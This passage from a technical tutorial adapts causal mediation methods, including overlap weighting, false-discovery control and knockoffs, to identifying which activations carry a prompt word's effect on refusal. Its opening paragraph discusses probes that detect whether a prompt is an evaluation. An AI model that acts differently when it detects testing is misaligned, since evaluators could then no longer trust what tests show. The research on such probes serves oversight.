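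Removing obvious surface cues may not restore overlap. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt is a test or an ordinary user's message. A standard probe labelled 94.5% of user messages as tests when they were formatted as benchmark questions. Devbunova then trained a new probe on test prompts and user messages that each came in both formats. The new probe labelled at least 98.5% of the test prompts as tests, and at most 7.2% of the user messages. The four sets of prompts still came from different sources or rewriting procedures, so the new probe may have relied on other surface cues.

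### The cost in effective prompts

The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted prompts that would give an equally precise average. In the earlier example of an activation that was on for 20% of prompts without the alarming word and 80% with it, 200 treated prompts had a weight of 4 and 800 had a weight of 0.25, so

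$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1000^2}{200\times 4^2+800\times 0.25^2}=\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{3{,}250}\approx 308.$$

Now suppose the activation is on for 1% of prompts without the word and 99% of prompts with it. It is off for only ten of the 1,000 treated prompts. Those ten each get a weight of 99, and the other 990 each get a weight of 1/99. The effective sample size is $1000^2/98{,}010\approx 10$. One more refusal among those ten prompts would raise the estimated refusal rate by about 10 percentage points.

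If the activation is on for all the treated prompts, the problem is harder to see, because every treated prompt has the same weight and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the full 1,000. The weighted refusal rate then equals the unweighted one, so the estimated indirect effect is zero even if the activation carries the word's entire effect.

In a large sample of $n$ treated prompts, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is approximately $n/(1+\chi^2)$, where

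$$\chi^2=E\left[\left(\frac{p(M\mid A=0)}{p(M\mid A=1)}-1\right)^2\,\middle|\,A=1\right]$$

measures how far the untreated activations differ from the treated ones. If an activation has a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, then $n_{\text{eff}}\approx n e^{-d^2}$. For 1,000 treated prompts and as many untreated ones, this gives:

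| Distance $d$ | Best possible accuracy | AUROC | Effective prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 368 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 0.86 | 105 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 18 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | below 1 |

The value calculated from real weights can never be below 1, so it would be too high in the last row. Accuracy alone does not determine how many effective prompts are lost. The on-off activation that left 308 effective prompts allows 80% accuracy, but a normally distributed activation with the same accuracy would leave only about 59.

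### Why more activations make it worse

Many activations that each reveal very little about the treatment can reveal it together. Suppose an activation is on for 45% of prompts without the word and 55% of prompts with it. A classifier using only this activation identifies the treatment correctly 55% of the time, and the effective sample size for 1,000 prompts is 961. With 100 such activations that vary independently within each group, accuracy rises to about 84%. The effective sample size is multiplied by 0.961 for each activation, so it falls to about 19.

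D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, derive general limits of this kind. They study strict overlap, which requires the probability of treatment, given the covariates, to stay between some $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. Under this condition, no classifier can predict the treatment with accuracy above $1-\eta$, however many covariates it uses. The total information that the covariates give about the treatment also has a fixed upper limit. Each covariate adds a non-negative amount to the information from the earlier ones, so with many covariates the average contribution must be close to zero. Their covariates precede the treatment, but the argument depends only on how the covariates are distributed in the treated and untreated groups, so it also applies to mediators.

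Including the next layer's near copy of a coordinate may do no harm, because it adds little new information. But correlated activations can also reveal the treatment. Suppose one coordinate encodes the topic plus a small shift for the alarming word, and another encodes the topic alone. If topics vary widely, neither coordinate by itself reveals much about the word, but subtracting one from the other isolates the shift. Adding features of the request to the treatment model can have the same result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that, in general, adding covariates makes unmeasured confounding less likely but the treatment easier to predict.

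### Checking for poor overlap

The first check is to train a classifier to predict the treatment from the chosen activations and measure its accuracy on held-out prompts. Both versions of a matched request should be in the training set or both in the held-out set. If the classifier's held-out accuracy is near 50%, any extreme weights come from fitting noise in the training data, and a simpler treatment model or more prompts will help. High held-out accuracy means that the activations reveal the word.

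The AUROC is a poor substitute for looking at the weights, because a few extreme cases can dominate the weights. Llorente-Saguer fitted harmfulness directions by two methods, with almost equal AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the two directions caught 80% and 71% of the harmful ones. A researcher should therefore also report $n_{\text{eff}}$, the largest weight and the share of the total weight held by the ten heaviest prompts. In the example with 1% and 99%, those ten prompts hold 99% of the total.

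After weighting, the treated activations should have the same averages and spread as the untreated ones. Checking this balance catches the case in which every treated prompt has the activation on but only a few untreated prompts do. In that case $n_{\text{eff}}$ looks perfect, but the activation is still on for 100% of the treated prompts after weighting. If the weights come from a few components, the researcher should check balance on the original activations too. Averages can also hide gaps in overlap within a topic. Chatton and colleagues' algorithm uses decision trees to search for subgroups without overlap, but it requires sorting continuous mediators into categories first.

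*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of gender bias in models that process images and text, combines activation replacement with inverse probability weighting, which it uses to check mediator overlap. But its formula contains the outcome $Y(1,M(0))$ itself, so the calculation does not show whether ordinary treated runs could have provided that outcome, a requirement of inverse odds weighting.

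### What each remedy changes

Trimming removes prompts whose predicted probability of treatment is too close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases with probabilities between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{\eta},$$

where the accuracy is that of the best possible classifier. If it is 99% and $\eta$ is 0.1, at least 90% of the prompts have to go. Trimming on activations also undermines the experiment, because the word itself changed them. The remaining treated and untreated prompts may contain different requests, even if a coin toss decided which requests got the word. Removing matched pairs together avoids this, but the pairs that remain are probably those in which the word changed the activations least.

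Truncation sets a maximum weight. In the example with 1% and 99%, suppose the model refuses 20% of treated prompts with the activation off and 60% with it on. On average, truncation has these results:

| Largest weight allowed | Effective prompts | Weighted refusal rate | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 20.4% | 39.2 points |
| 10 | 12 | 23.6% | 36.0 points |
| 1 | 40 | 40.0% | 19.6 points |

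Truncation moves the weighted activations back towards their treated values, so part of the indirect effect is counted as direct. Here, truncating enough to reach even 40 effective prompts halves the estimate. Chatton and colleagues use a rule that sets the lowest allowed probability at $5/(\sqrt n\,\ln n)$. With 2,000 prompts, this rule allows weights up to 67, so it would change little in this example.

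*Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) notes that the standard way of estimating treatment probabilities does not directly control how unequal the weights become. The alternative, choosing weights that make the groups match, can reduce needless variation, but no weights can reproduce an activation value missing from the treated prompts.

A weaker edit, such as a milder word, reduces the effect but improves overlap much faster. With a normally distributed activation, reducing the distance between the groups from 2 standard deviations to 1 raises $n_{\text{eff}}$ from 18 to 368. If the effect on refusal halves too, the same relative precision requires about four times as many effective prompts, and the weaker edit provides 20 times as many. But the weaker edit is a different treatment, so the result describes the milder word, and a stronger word might act through other activations.

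Taking the activations from a later position changes the mediator. In the test on Qwen-3-8B, the probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option fell almost to chance halfway through the written reasoning, then rose again to 95% near the end. Overlap would be good at the midpoint, but apparently because the information about the hint was elsewhere, and later tokens can still attend to the hint in the prompt. Activations taken during the reasoning also have the problem, described earlier, that the treatment affects the words the model has already written.

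A smaller component, such as one attention head, is less likely than the full residual stream to reveal which input was given, but it still may. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) trained probes on the separate outputs of attention and feed-forward networks and found that early attention outputs contain information about harmfulness. Any part of the effect that bypasses the smaller component counts as direct.

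### Compression that discards the effect

Reducing the activations to a few components also changes the mediator, which is easy to miss because the components still seem to represent the whole set. In a constructed example, the activations have two coordinates. The first records the topic and has a standard deviation of 10. The second has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the alarming word raises it by 6. Refusal depends only on the second coordinate, so the two coordinates together carry the word's entire effect on refusal.

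With both coordinates, a classifier identifies the treatment almost perfectly and weighting fails. Keeping only the first principal component preserves the topic but drops the second coordinate. The classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, the weights are nearly equal, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1,000. The compressed mediator passes every check, including balance, but the estimated indirect effect is zero. Only a balance check on the original coordinates would show that the second coordinate is still 6 units higher in the treated group.

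Measurements on real models suggest that discarding one direction out of hundreds or thousands could easily make overlap look good, even though that direction may be the one that matters. In Llorente-Saguer's study, the leading principal component of harmless prompts was on average 82 degrees from the harmfulness direction, almost a right angle, and had an AUROC of only 0.665. A component fitted to both kinds of prompt might do better. In four chat models, removing a single harmfulness direction and fitting a new probe to what remained lowered the average AUROC to about 0.60.

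Weighting on a compressed summary $U$ of the activations gives the same indirect effect as weighting on all of them if refusal among treated prompts depends on the activations only through $U$. $U$ can discard anything that reveals the word but doesn't affect refusal. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a similar summary for ordinary covariates, called a prognostic score, which often has better overlap than the full set. $U$ is hard to find because a researcher would estimate it from treated prompts, but it has to predict refusal correctly at the activation values of untreated prompts, where treated prompts are scarce.

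### When weighting is still usable

An indirect effect requires some separation between the groups, because activations that the word does not change cannot carry its effect. With equal numbers of treated and untreated prompts and no confounding, the best classifier's accuracy must be at least

$$\frac{1+|\text{indirect effect}|}{2}.$$

This holds because refusal rates lie between 0 and 1, so a change in the distribution of the activations cannot change the average rate by more than the share of prompts it moves. An indirect effect of 26 percentage points requires an accuracy of at least 63%, so the activations under the two inputs can still overlap substantially. In the running example, the activation allows 82.5% accuracy, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 275 for the 1,000 treated prompts. An indirect effect of 90 points requires an accuracy of at least 95%, and in a large sample of 1,000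 treated prompts, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is then at most 100.

Inverse odds weighting therefore works best for moderate effects and small mediators, such as one attention head, a few directions or an SAE latent that the word activates on some prompts but not others. The effective sample size should be in the hundreds, and the weights should balance every original activation in the set that predicts refusal. A full residual stream rarely meets these conditions. Patching does not require overlap, but it can produce combinations of activations that no prompt would produce.

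## Testing many correlated activations one by one

To find which mediators in a set carry an effect, statisticians usually apply the product formula to each one. For mediator $j$, they test whether $\alpha_j\beta_j$ is zero, where $\alpha_j$ is the treatment's effect on the mediator and $\beta_j$ is the mediator's effect on the outcome with the treatment and the other mediators held fixed.

These tests rely on a regression model rather than weights, so poor overlap does not make them fail in the same way. The estimate of $\beta_j$ comes mostly from differences among prompts in the same treatment group. If the alarming word moves an activation far outside its usual range, the regression assumes that the slope within each group also holds across the gap between the groups.

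### Three ways for the product to be zero

The null hypothesis for one mediator is

$$H_{0j}:\ \alpha_j\beta_j=0.$$

It is true if the treatment does not affect the mediator, if the mediator does not affect the outcome, or if both links are missing. Statisticians call such a hypothesis a composite null. In a constructed example, a researcher tests 10,000 SAE latents as mediators of the alarming word's effect on refusal:

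| Word affects latent | Latent affects refusal | Number of latents | Chance that both P-values are below $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9,000 | $t^2$ |
| Yes | No | 600 | about $t$ |
| No | Yes | 350 | about $t$ |
| Yes | Yes | 50 | close to 1 |

The usual test calculates a P-value for each link and keeps the larger one, so a latent counts as a mediator only if both links are significant. If neither link exists and the two P-values are independent, the probability that both fall below 0.05 is only $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. If only one link exists and it is easy to detect, the probability is about 5%, as intended. The test is therefore much too strict for latents with neither link, which are often the majority.

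This strictness reduces power when the researcher corrects for multiple testing. The standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, uses the highest threshold $t$ that keeps the expected number of false findings within a target share of all findings. It estimates that number as $10{,}000t$, as if each of the 10,000 latents could pass by accident with probability $t$. Suppose the target FDR is 10% and the 50 mediators all have P-values close to zero. The procedure then sets $t$ at about 0.0005. The true expected number of false findings is $950t+9{,}000t^2$, which would permit a threshold of 0.0056, eleven times as high. The procedure could therefore miss mediators with weaker evidence, whose P-values fall between the two thresholds.

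HDMT, a method that Dai, Stanford and LeBlanc published in 2022, estimates the mix of null types from the data. Osarfo, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMA*, use it as the last step of their own method. With $m$ candidates, of which $R(t)$ pass the threshold, the estimated FDR is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDR}}(t)=\frac{m\left(\hat\pi_{01}t+\hat\pi_{10}t+\hat\pi_{00}t^2\right)}{\max(1,R(t))}.$$

Here $\pi_{00}$ is the share of candidates with neither link, $\pi_{01}$ the share with only the link to the outcome, and $\pi_{10}$ the share with only the link from the treatment. P-values for a missing link are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those for a real link cluster near 0. The share of candidates with both P-values above 0.5, divided by 0.25, therefore estimates $\pi_{00}$. In the example, about 2,250 latents would meet this condition, and dividing by 0.25 gives the correct count of 9,000.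 Similarly, the share with the first P-value above 0.5, divided by 0.5, estimates $\pi_{00}+\pi_{01}$, and the same calculation with the second P-value estimates $\pi_{00}+\pi_{10}$.

DACT, the divide-aggregate composite-null test, also dates from 2022. It gives each candidate a new P-value, which is a weighted average of the P-value for $\alpha_j$, the P-value for $\beta_j$, and the square of the larger one. Each number's weight is the estimated share of the null type for which that number would be correct. In the example, a latent with P-values of almost 0 for $\alpha_j$ and 0.04 for $\beta_j$ would get a combined value of about 0.004. This overstates the evidence for that latent, because it clearly responds to the word and the only open question is whether it affects refusal, for which the P-value is 0.04. HDMT also works only on average over the whole list. Of the 5.6 false findings expected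 at its threshold in the example, 5.3 are latents with one real link.

Neither correction helps much with raw activations. Nearly all activations downstream of the changed word respond to it, and with a few thousand prompts most of their P-values for $\alpha_j$ will be tiny. The larger P-value is then the one for $\beta_j$, and HDMT gives almost the same threshold as Benjamini–Hochberg. The corrections are more useful for SAE latents, because many latents are unrelated to both the word and refusal.

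### From thousands of candidates to a short list

When candidates outnumber prompts, ordinary regression cannot estimate the $\beta_j$. The HIMA family of methods, which began in genetics in 2016, deals with this in four steps:

1. **Screening.** Rank the candidates by a quick measure and discard most of them. HIMA ranks them by the estimated $\alpha_j$ alone. Its successor HIMA2 uses the product of the two effects, each from a regression with one mediator at a time.
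2. **Penalised regression.** Regress the outcome on the treatment and the remaining candidates, with a penalty on large coefficients. The lasso, the most common version, adds $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ to the quantity that the regression minimises, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
3. **Debiasing.** The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, so the estimates have no simple P-values. The debiased lasso adds back a correction based on what the regression left unexplained.
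4. **Error control.** Combine the P-values for $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, and choose a threshold that controls the FDR.

If the treatment has already been regressed out of both $y$ and $M$, the debiased estimate is

$$\hat\beta^{\,d}=\hat\beta+\frac1n\,\Omega M^\top\!\left(y-M\hat\beta\right),$$

where $\Omega$ approximates the inverse of the mediators' covariance matrix. Its errors are roughly normal if only a few of the true coefficients differ from zero and the approximation is good.

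Screening and testing on the same data can make the P-values too small, because a candidate may survive the screening partly through luck. A researcher with a language model can avoid this by screening on one set of requests and testing on another, which medical researchers rarely have enough patients to do. The methods in this family assume independent cases, so they suit randomly assigned requests better than matched pairs.

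### What correlation does to the estimates

Suppose two activations have a correlation of $r$ among prompts with the same treatment. In a regression that includes both, the standard error of each coefficient is larger than it would be for uncorrelated activations by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

At $r=0.9$ the factor is 2.3, and at $r=0.99$ it is 7.1. With a correlation of 0.99, an activation whose coefficient would otherwise be seven standard errors from zero is only one standard error from zero, so the test does not detect it. The researcher would need about 50 times as many prompts to make up for this correlation.

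A sparse penalty hides this uncertainty by selecting one of the two activations. The lasso penalty depends on $|\beta_1|+|\beta_2|$, so moving part of the effect from one activation to the other does not change the penalty, and chance variation in the data can determine which one is selected. Suppose only the first activation affects a refusal score, and its correlation with the score is 0.2. The second activation then has a correlation of 0.198 with the score. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the second will look like the better predictor about a third of the time. Poux-Médard, Kamary and colleagues (2026) warn in *LaMe* that selection can become "effectively arbitrary" when mediators are strongly correlated.

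Testing each activation in its own regression avoids the large standard errors, but with enough prompts, both activations would be significant, along with any other activation that correlates with a real mediator.

The data still give a precise estimate of the pair's summed coefficient, $\beta_1+\beta_2$, with a standard error almost the same as that of a single coefficient with no correlated partner. It is therefore safer to group near copies before testing, for example all activations with correlations above 0.95, and to treat each group as one candidate. An experimenter can then separate the members of a group by patching one and leaving the others unchanged.

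### Linear methods for correlated mediators

CHIMA changes the screening and debiasing steps to cope with correlation. For screening it uses a method called high-dimensional ordinary least squares projection. If $Z$ is the matrix of all the mediators and the treatment, the estimates are

$$Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Y.$$

This formula gives the set of coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among the many that fit the data perfectly. It divides an effect about equally between two activations that are near copies of each other, so both tend to pass the screening. CHIMA multiplies each estimated coefficient by the estimated $\alpha_j$ and keeps the $n/\ln n$ candidates with the largest products, which is 67 for 400 cases and 264 for 2,000.

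For debiasing, CHIMA looks for a weighting $v_j$ of the cases that picks up mediator $j$ but is nearly unrelated to everything else. With $W$ for the other mediators and the treatment, it minimises

$$\frac{v_j^\top(WW^\top+\delta I)\,v_j}{(v_j^\top M_j)^2},$$

where $M_j$ holds the values of mediator $j$ and $\delta$ limits the noise. The estimate of $\beta_j$ is then $v_j^\top Y/v_j^\top M_j$. The minimum has an exact formula, so the method is fast. An analysis of 57,630 genes took about a minute and a half on ten processor cores.

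Osarfo and colleagues simulated 400 cases with 6,000 or 8,000 mediators, of which four or six were real, and repeated each setting 500 times with a target FDR of 5%. With 8,000 mediators and six real ones, the results were:

| Correlation among the mediators | CHIMA: share of real mediators found | HIMA2 | HIMA | CHIMA: false share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 between every pair | 76% | 78% | 73% | 3.6% |
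| 0.85 between neighbours, fading with distance | 86% | 97% | 77% | 4.7% |
| −0.85 between neighbours, alternating in sign | 78% | 66% | 42% | 7.3% |
| Four shared factors | 89% | 75% | 13% | 6.4% |

CHIMA is therefore not always better, since HIMA2 outperformed it when all the correlations were positive. HIMA failed in the last setting because its screening step kept only 14% of the real mediators. Screening activations by their response to the treatment alone would also work poorly, because nearly all of them respond.

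In data on Parkinson's disease, CHIMA selected 36 genes as mediators of the disease's effect on the share of one type of brain cell, and HIMA2 found only three of the same genes. We can't check by experiment in these data which list is better. A gene's expression in a tissue sample also depends on which cells the sample contains, so the outcome may have influenced the mediators.

A second approach removes the variation that the mediators share. Shi, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects*, call their version FADMT. It first regresses each mediator on the treatment. It then models what remains, $r_i$, as a few common factors plus a part specific to each mediator:

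$$r_i=Bf_i+u_i.$$

Principal component analysis estimates the factors $f_i$, and the largest relative drop between successive eigenvalues determines how many to use. The final regression predicts the outcome from the treatment, the factors and the specific parts $u_i$, with a lasso penalty on the coefficients of $u_i$ only. After debiasing, these coefficients give the P-values for $\beta_j$. In a language model, the factors would probably represent broad properties of the request, such as its topic or length. They would not include the average effect of the alarming word, because the first regression removes it.

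Shi and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 300 cases and 500 mediators for each of five correlation patterns, with a target FDR of 10%. FADMT had an FDR between 5.7% and 9.7% and found at least 91% of the real mediators. The same procedure without the factor adjustment reached an FDR of 64% in the worst case, where every pair of mediators had a correlation of 0.8.

The simulation avoids one difficulty. FADMT assumes that hardly any candidates affect the outcome without responding to the treatment, and estimates the number of false findings as

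$$m\left[\hat\pi_0t^2+(1-\hat\pi_0)t\right],$$

where $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated share of mediators that do not respond to the treatment. In the simulation, all ten mediators that affected the outcome also responded, so the assumption was exactly true. A language model has many activations that encode the topic and affect refusal whether or not the alarming word is present. In the example with 10,000 latents, 350 are of this kind, and the formula would allow a true FDR of about 14% at a target of 10%. A researcher could avoid this by keeping the factor adjustment and using HDMT for the last step.

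CHIMA and FADMT both assume a linear model with a continuous outcome. Osarfo and colleagues say CHIMA would be difficult to extend to yes-or-no outcomes, because its screening and debiasing steps depend on a continuous one. If the behaviour is a single token, a researcher can use the difference between two logits as the outcome. For whole responses, the share of refusals among several answers to the same prompt is closer to continuous than a single label, but the published error rates may not apply to it.

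### Effects spread over many activations

Screening and sparse penalties both assume that a few mediators carry most of the effect. If hundreds of neurons each carry a little, screening may discard most of them, and none may pass the final threshold. The method in *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* does not need this assumption. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, and then corrects the bias this causes. It estimates the $\alpha_j$ on one half of the data and the $\beta_j$ on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In large samples, this average has half the variance of an estimate from a single split. The method gives confidence intervals for the total indirect effect and for single mediators, but it only handles continuous outcomes.

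Poux-Médard and colleagues instead replace the mediators with a few latent variables, which they estimate from the treatment, mediators and outcome together. Their analysis implies that when a study has one treatment and one outcome, as in the running example, a model with two or more latent variables can reproduce any covariances between the mediators and those two variables, so it is ordinary regression in another form. A model with one latent variable does simplify the data, but it finds a single direction in the activation space instead of a list of mediators.

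### A Bayesian model for yes-or-no outcomes

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis for Generalized Linear Models Using Bayesian Variable Selection*, model a yes-or-no outcome directly, using logistic regression on the treatment, the mediators and any covariates. They model the mediators as jointly normal with one common factor. Each $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ has a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which it is either exactly zero or drawn from a wide normal distribution. The analysis calculates the probability, given the data, that both of a mediator's coefficients are non-zero, and selects the mediator if this probability is above 0.5.

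The prior for the first link takes account of correlation. If $\gamma_j=1$ means that the treatment affects mediator $j$, then before seeing the data

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\gamma_j=1\mid\text{the other }\gamma)=\eta_1+\eta_2\sum_{l}r_{jl}\gamma_l,$$

where the sum covers the neighbours of mediator $j$ and $r_{jl}$ measures how strongly each is associated with it. A mediator is therefore more likely to enter the model if similar mediators are already in it. If $\eta_2$ is too large, the number of selected mediators can jump abruptly, so Bae and colleagues run short trial analyses to find a value below that point. The prior for the second link allows $\beta_j$ to be non-zero only if $\gamma_j=1$, which saves computation.

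The simulations used 1,000 cases and 300 candidate mediators. The exposure affected 30 of the candidates, and 18 of those 30 were real mediators because they also affected the outcome. Over 120 simulated datasets with weakly correlated mediators, the model with a correlation term found 71% of the real mediators, and 11% of its selections were false. Without that term, it found 59%, and 27% of its selections were false. When the mediators were independent, the two versions performed equally well.

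A harder simulation copied the correlations among 298 substances in the blood of 466 people. The method found 50% of the real mediators, compared with 29% for the simpler version, but 28% of its selections were false. In another simulation, the exposure affected no mediators, yet the method still selected 1.4 on average. The cut-off of 0.5 therefore does not control the FDR. The method also underestimated the effects. For the strongest mediators, the true contribution to the log odds was 0.60, but the average estimate was 0.38.

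Computation limits the method to a short list of activations. With 466 people and 298 mediators, 10,000 steps of the sampling algorithm took about half an hour on a laptop, and the simulations used 100,000 steps per dataset. Bae and colleagues also calculate the total log odds ratio by adding the products $\alpha_j\beta_j$ to the direct coefficient. This sum is inexact for common outcomes because odds ratios are non-collapsible. The error matters less for selection, which depends only on whether the coefficients are zero. A researcher could use the method to choose candidate activations and then measure their effects by patching.

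### Knockoffs

Linear and logistic models can miss a mediator that affects the outcome only in combination with another. In a language model, for example, a latent for weapons might lead to refusal only when a latent for harmful intent is also active. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed the GKMS method for such cases in *Model-free High Dimensional Mediator Selection with False Discovery Rate Control*. Its null hypotheses are defined by dependence rather than coefficients. A candidate is a mediator if it depends on the treatment and the outcome depends on it given the treatment and all the other mediators.

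GKMS uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the mediators. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other mediators as its original, but no link of its own to the outcome. The researcher trains a model to predict the outcome from the originals and knockoffs together, then compares each original's importance in the model with its knockoff's. An original with no link of its own to the outcome is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it.

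For each mediator, GKMS calculates the importance of the original ($Z_j$) and of the knockoff ($\tilde Z_j$), once for the link with the treatment ($a$) and once for the link with the outcome ($b$). It multiplies the differences:

$$W_j=(Z_j^a-\tilde Z_j^a)(Z_j^b-\tilde Z_j^b).$$

If either link is missing, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are false. For a target FDR of $q$, the method selects every mediator with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest positive $t$ that satisfies

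$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with 100 to 500 mediators, 21 of them real, and correlations from 0 to 0.9. The target false discovery rate (FDR) was 20%. In linear settings, GKMS performed about as well as the best existing methods, and better when the treatment had weak effects on the mediators. When the outcome depended only on products of pairs of mediators, GKMS found 75% to 87% of the real ones, with an FDR between 8% and 12%. None of the five other methods found more than 17%. These simulations used continuous outcomes, but the framework also allows categorical ones, and a researcher could use a random forest that predicts refusal.

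The formula for $\tau$ sets a minimum number of findings. The numerator is 1 even when there are no large negative values, so the method selects at least $1/q$ mediators or none. At a target of 10%, the minimum is ten, which makes the method unsuitable for a layer in which three or four attention heads carry the effect.

The theoretical guarantee also requires separate halves of the data for the two links and only weak dependence among the statistics for the first link. Wang and colleagues did not split the data in their simulations, and the FDR still stayed below the target. Activations could violate the weak-dependence condition more seriously than the simulated mediators did, because many activations vary with the same features of the request.

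*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to SAE latents. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and recorded an SAE's 32,768 latents at one layer. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and fitted a logistic regression to the label with a lasso penalty. The knockoff procedure selected 129 latents at a target FDR of 10%.

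The study has no treatment, and its outcome is a property of the text rather than the model's behaviour. Like a successful probe, a selected latent predicts the label but may not affect what the model writes. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the associations may not be causal. To look for mediators, a researcher would have to change the input, use the model's response as the outcome, and test both links as GKMS does.

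Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. The test cannot establish that the rest carry none, because a latent that does carry information can miss the threshold through lack of power. The knockoffs are also a poor match for sparse latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, so they are almost never exactly zero, while one of the selected latents was zero on about 95% of the sentences. This makes the comparison unfair for such latents, and the 10% guarantee is only approximate.

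The other problem is latents that are near copies of each other. The type of knockoff in this study keeps the same distance between every latent and its knockoff, and the most strongly correlated latents limit that distance. If all the latents have a variance of 1 and just two have a correlation of 0.99, every knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. A single redundant pair can therefore weaken the test for all 512 latents. It helps to use a type of knockoff that allows a different distance for each latent, or to remove near copies beforehand.

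### Latents that are mostly zero

*CRAmed* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for microbiome data that allows for mediators with many zeros. It models the count of each kind of bacteria in two parts. With some probability the count is zero because the bacteria are absent. Otherwise it follows a negative binomial distribution, a common model for counts that vary widely. The treatment can change the probability of absence, the average abundance, or both.

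To test whether a kind of bacteria affects the outcome, CRAmed compares its real counts with random ones:

1. Fit the two-part model to the counts, given the treatment and any covariates, and subtract the predicted counts.
2. Use a lasso regression to predict the outcome from the treatment, the covariates and all the other bacteria, and subtract the predictions.
3. Measure how strongly the two sets of remainders are related.
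4. Draw new counts at random from the fitted model, repeat the measurement, and do this $B$ times.
5. If $k$ of the random draws give a relationship at least as strong as the real one, the P-value is $(1+k)/(1+B)$.

A separate test checks whether the treatment affects either part of the count model, and CRAmed uses the larger of the two P-values. Liu and colleagues simulated 100 or 200 people with 100 or 1,000 kinds of bacteria, five of them real mediators, and a continuous outcome. Between 50% and 60% of the counts were zero. CRAmed found a larger share of the real mediators than the other methods did. A version that treated the counts as normally distributed missed many more.

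The test would suit SAE latents better if the second part of its model were a continuous distribution of positive values, such as a gamma distribution, because latents are not counts. The random draws for each latent should also depend on the other latents. CRAmed draws each mediator from the treatment and covariates alone, and in the simulations the bacteria were independent of one another given the treatment, covariates and sequencing depth. Any effect of a real mediator that the lasso fails to remove could make latents correlated with it look significant.

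The test should also use many more random draws. Liu and colleagues used 100, so no P-value could be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01. With 100 candidates and a target FDR of 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would then select nothing unless at least 20 candidates reached this minimum. Extra draws don't require new runs of the language model, so 10,000 would be practical for a short list.

CRAmed also divides each indirect effect into a part due to presence and a part due to abundance. For an SAE latent, let $q_a$ be the share of prompts on which it is active under treatment $a$, and $\lambda_a$ its average strength when active. The indirect effect is

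$$\beta_j(q_1\lambda_1-q_0\lambda_0)=\underbrace{\beta_j\lambda_1(q_1-q_0)}_{\text{presence}}+\underbrace{\beta_jq_0(\lambda_1-\lambda_0)}_{\text{strength}}.$$

In a constructed example, the alarming word raises the share of prompts on which a latent is active from 10% to 40%, and its average strength when active from 2 to 3. Its average over all prompts therefore rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Each unit of strength raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, so the indirect effect is $0.1\times(1.2-0.2)$, or 10 points. Of these, 9 points come from the latent being active on more prompts and 1 point from its being stronger. This would suggest that the word mainly activates the latent on requests where it would otherwise be inactive.

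The division depends on the order of the two changes. CRAmed changes the presence at the treated strength. If the strength changes first, the same latent has a presence effect of 6 points and a strength effect of 4. A researcher should report both versions. The formula also assumes that refusal rises in proportion to the latent's strength. If refusal depends only on whether the latent is active, the strength effect is zero, and an on-off version of the latent would be a better mediator.

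### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on the number of candidates, how strongly they are correlated, and the type of outcome. With any method, a list of residual-stream coordinates depends on the choice of axes, and no analysis of ordinary runs will find backup heads, which matter only when another head fails.

| Situation | Method | Yes-or-no outcome? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
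| A few dozen heads and thousands of prompts | Joint logistic regression, then the larger P-value with FDR control | Yes | Misses interactions unless the model includes them |
| Near copies, with correlations above about 0.95 | Test each group of copies as one candidate | Yes | Does not show which member matters |
| Thousands of candidates, with a few strong mediators | CHIMA | No | Can find fewer mediators than HIMA2 when all correlations are positive |
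| Candidates that share broad variation, such as topic | FADMT, with HDMT as the last step | No | Simulations did not test this combination |
| Effect spread over many weak mediators | Debiased ridge regression | No | Assumes a linear model |
| At most a few hundred candidates and refusal labels | Bayesian selection (Bae and colleagues) | Yes | Slow, with no guaranteed FDR |
| Mediators that act in combination | GKMS | Yes, but simulations used continuous outcomes | Selects at least $1/q$ mediators or none |
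| SAE latents that are mostly zero | CRAmed, adapted to continuous and correlated latents | Not as published | Simulations did not test the adapted version |

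## Confounding between activations and behaviour

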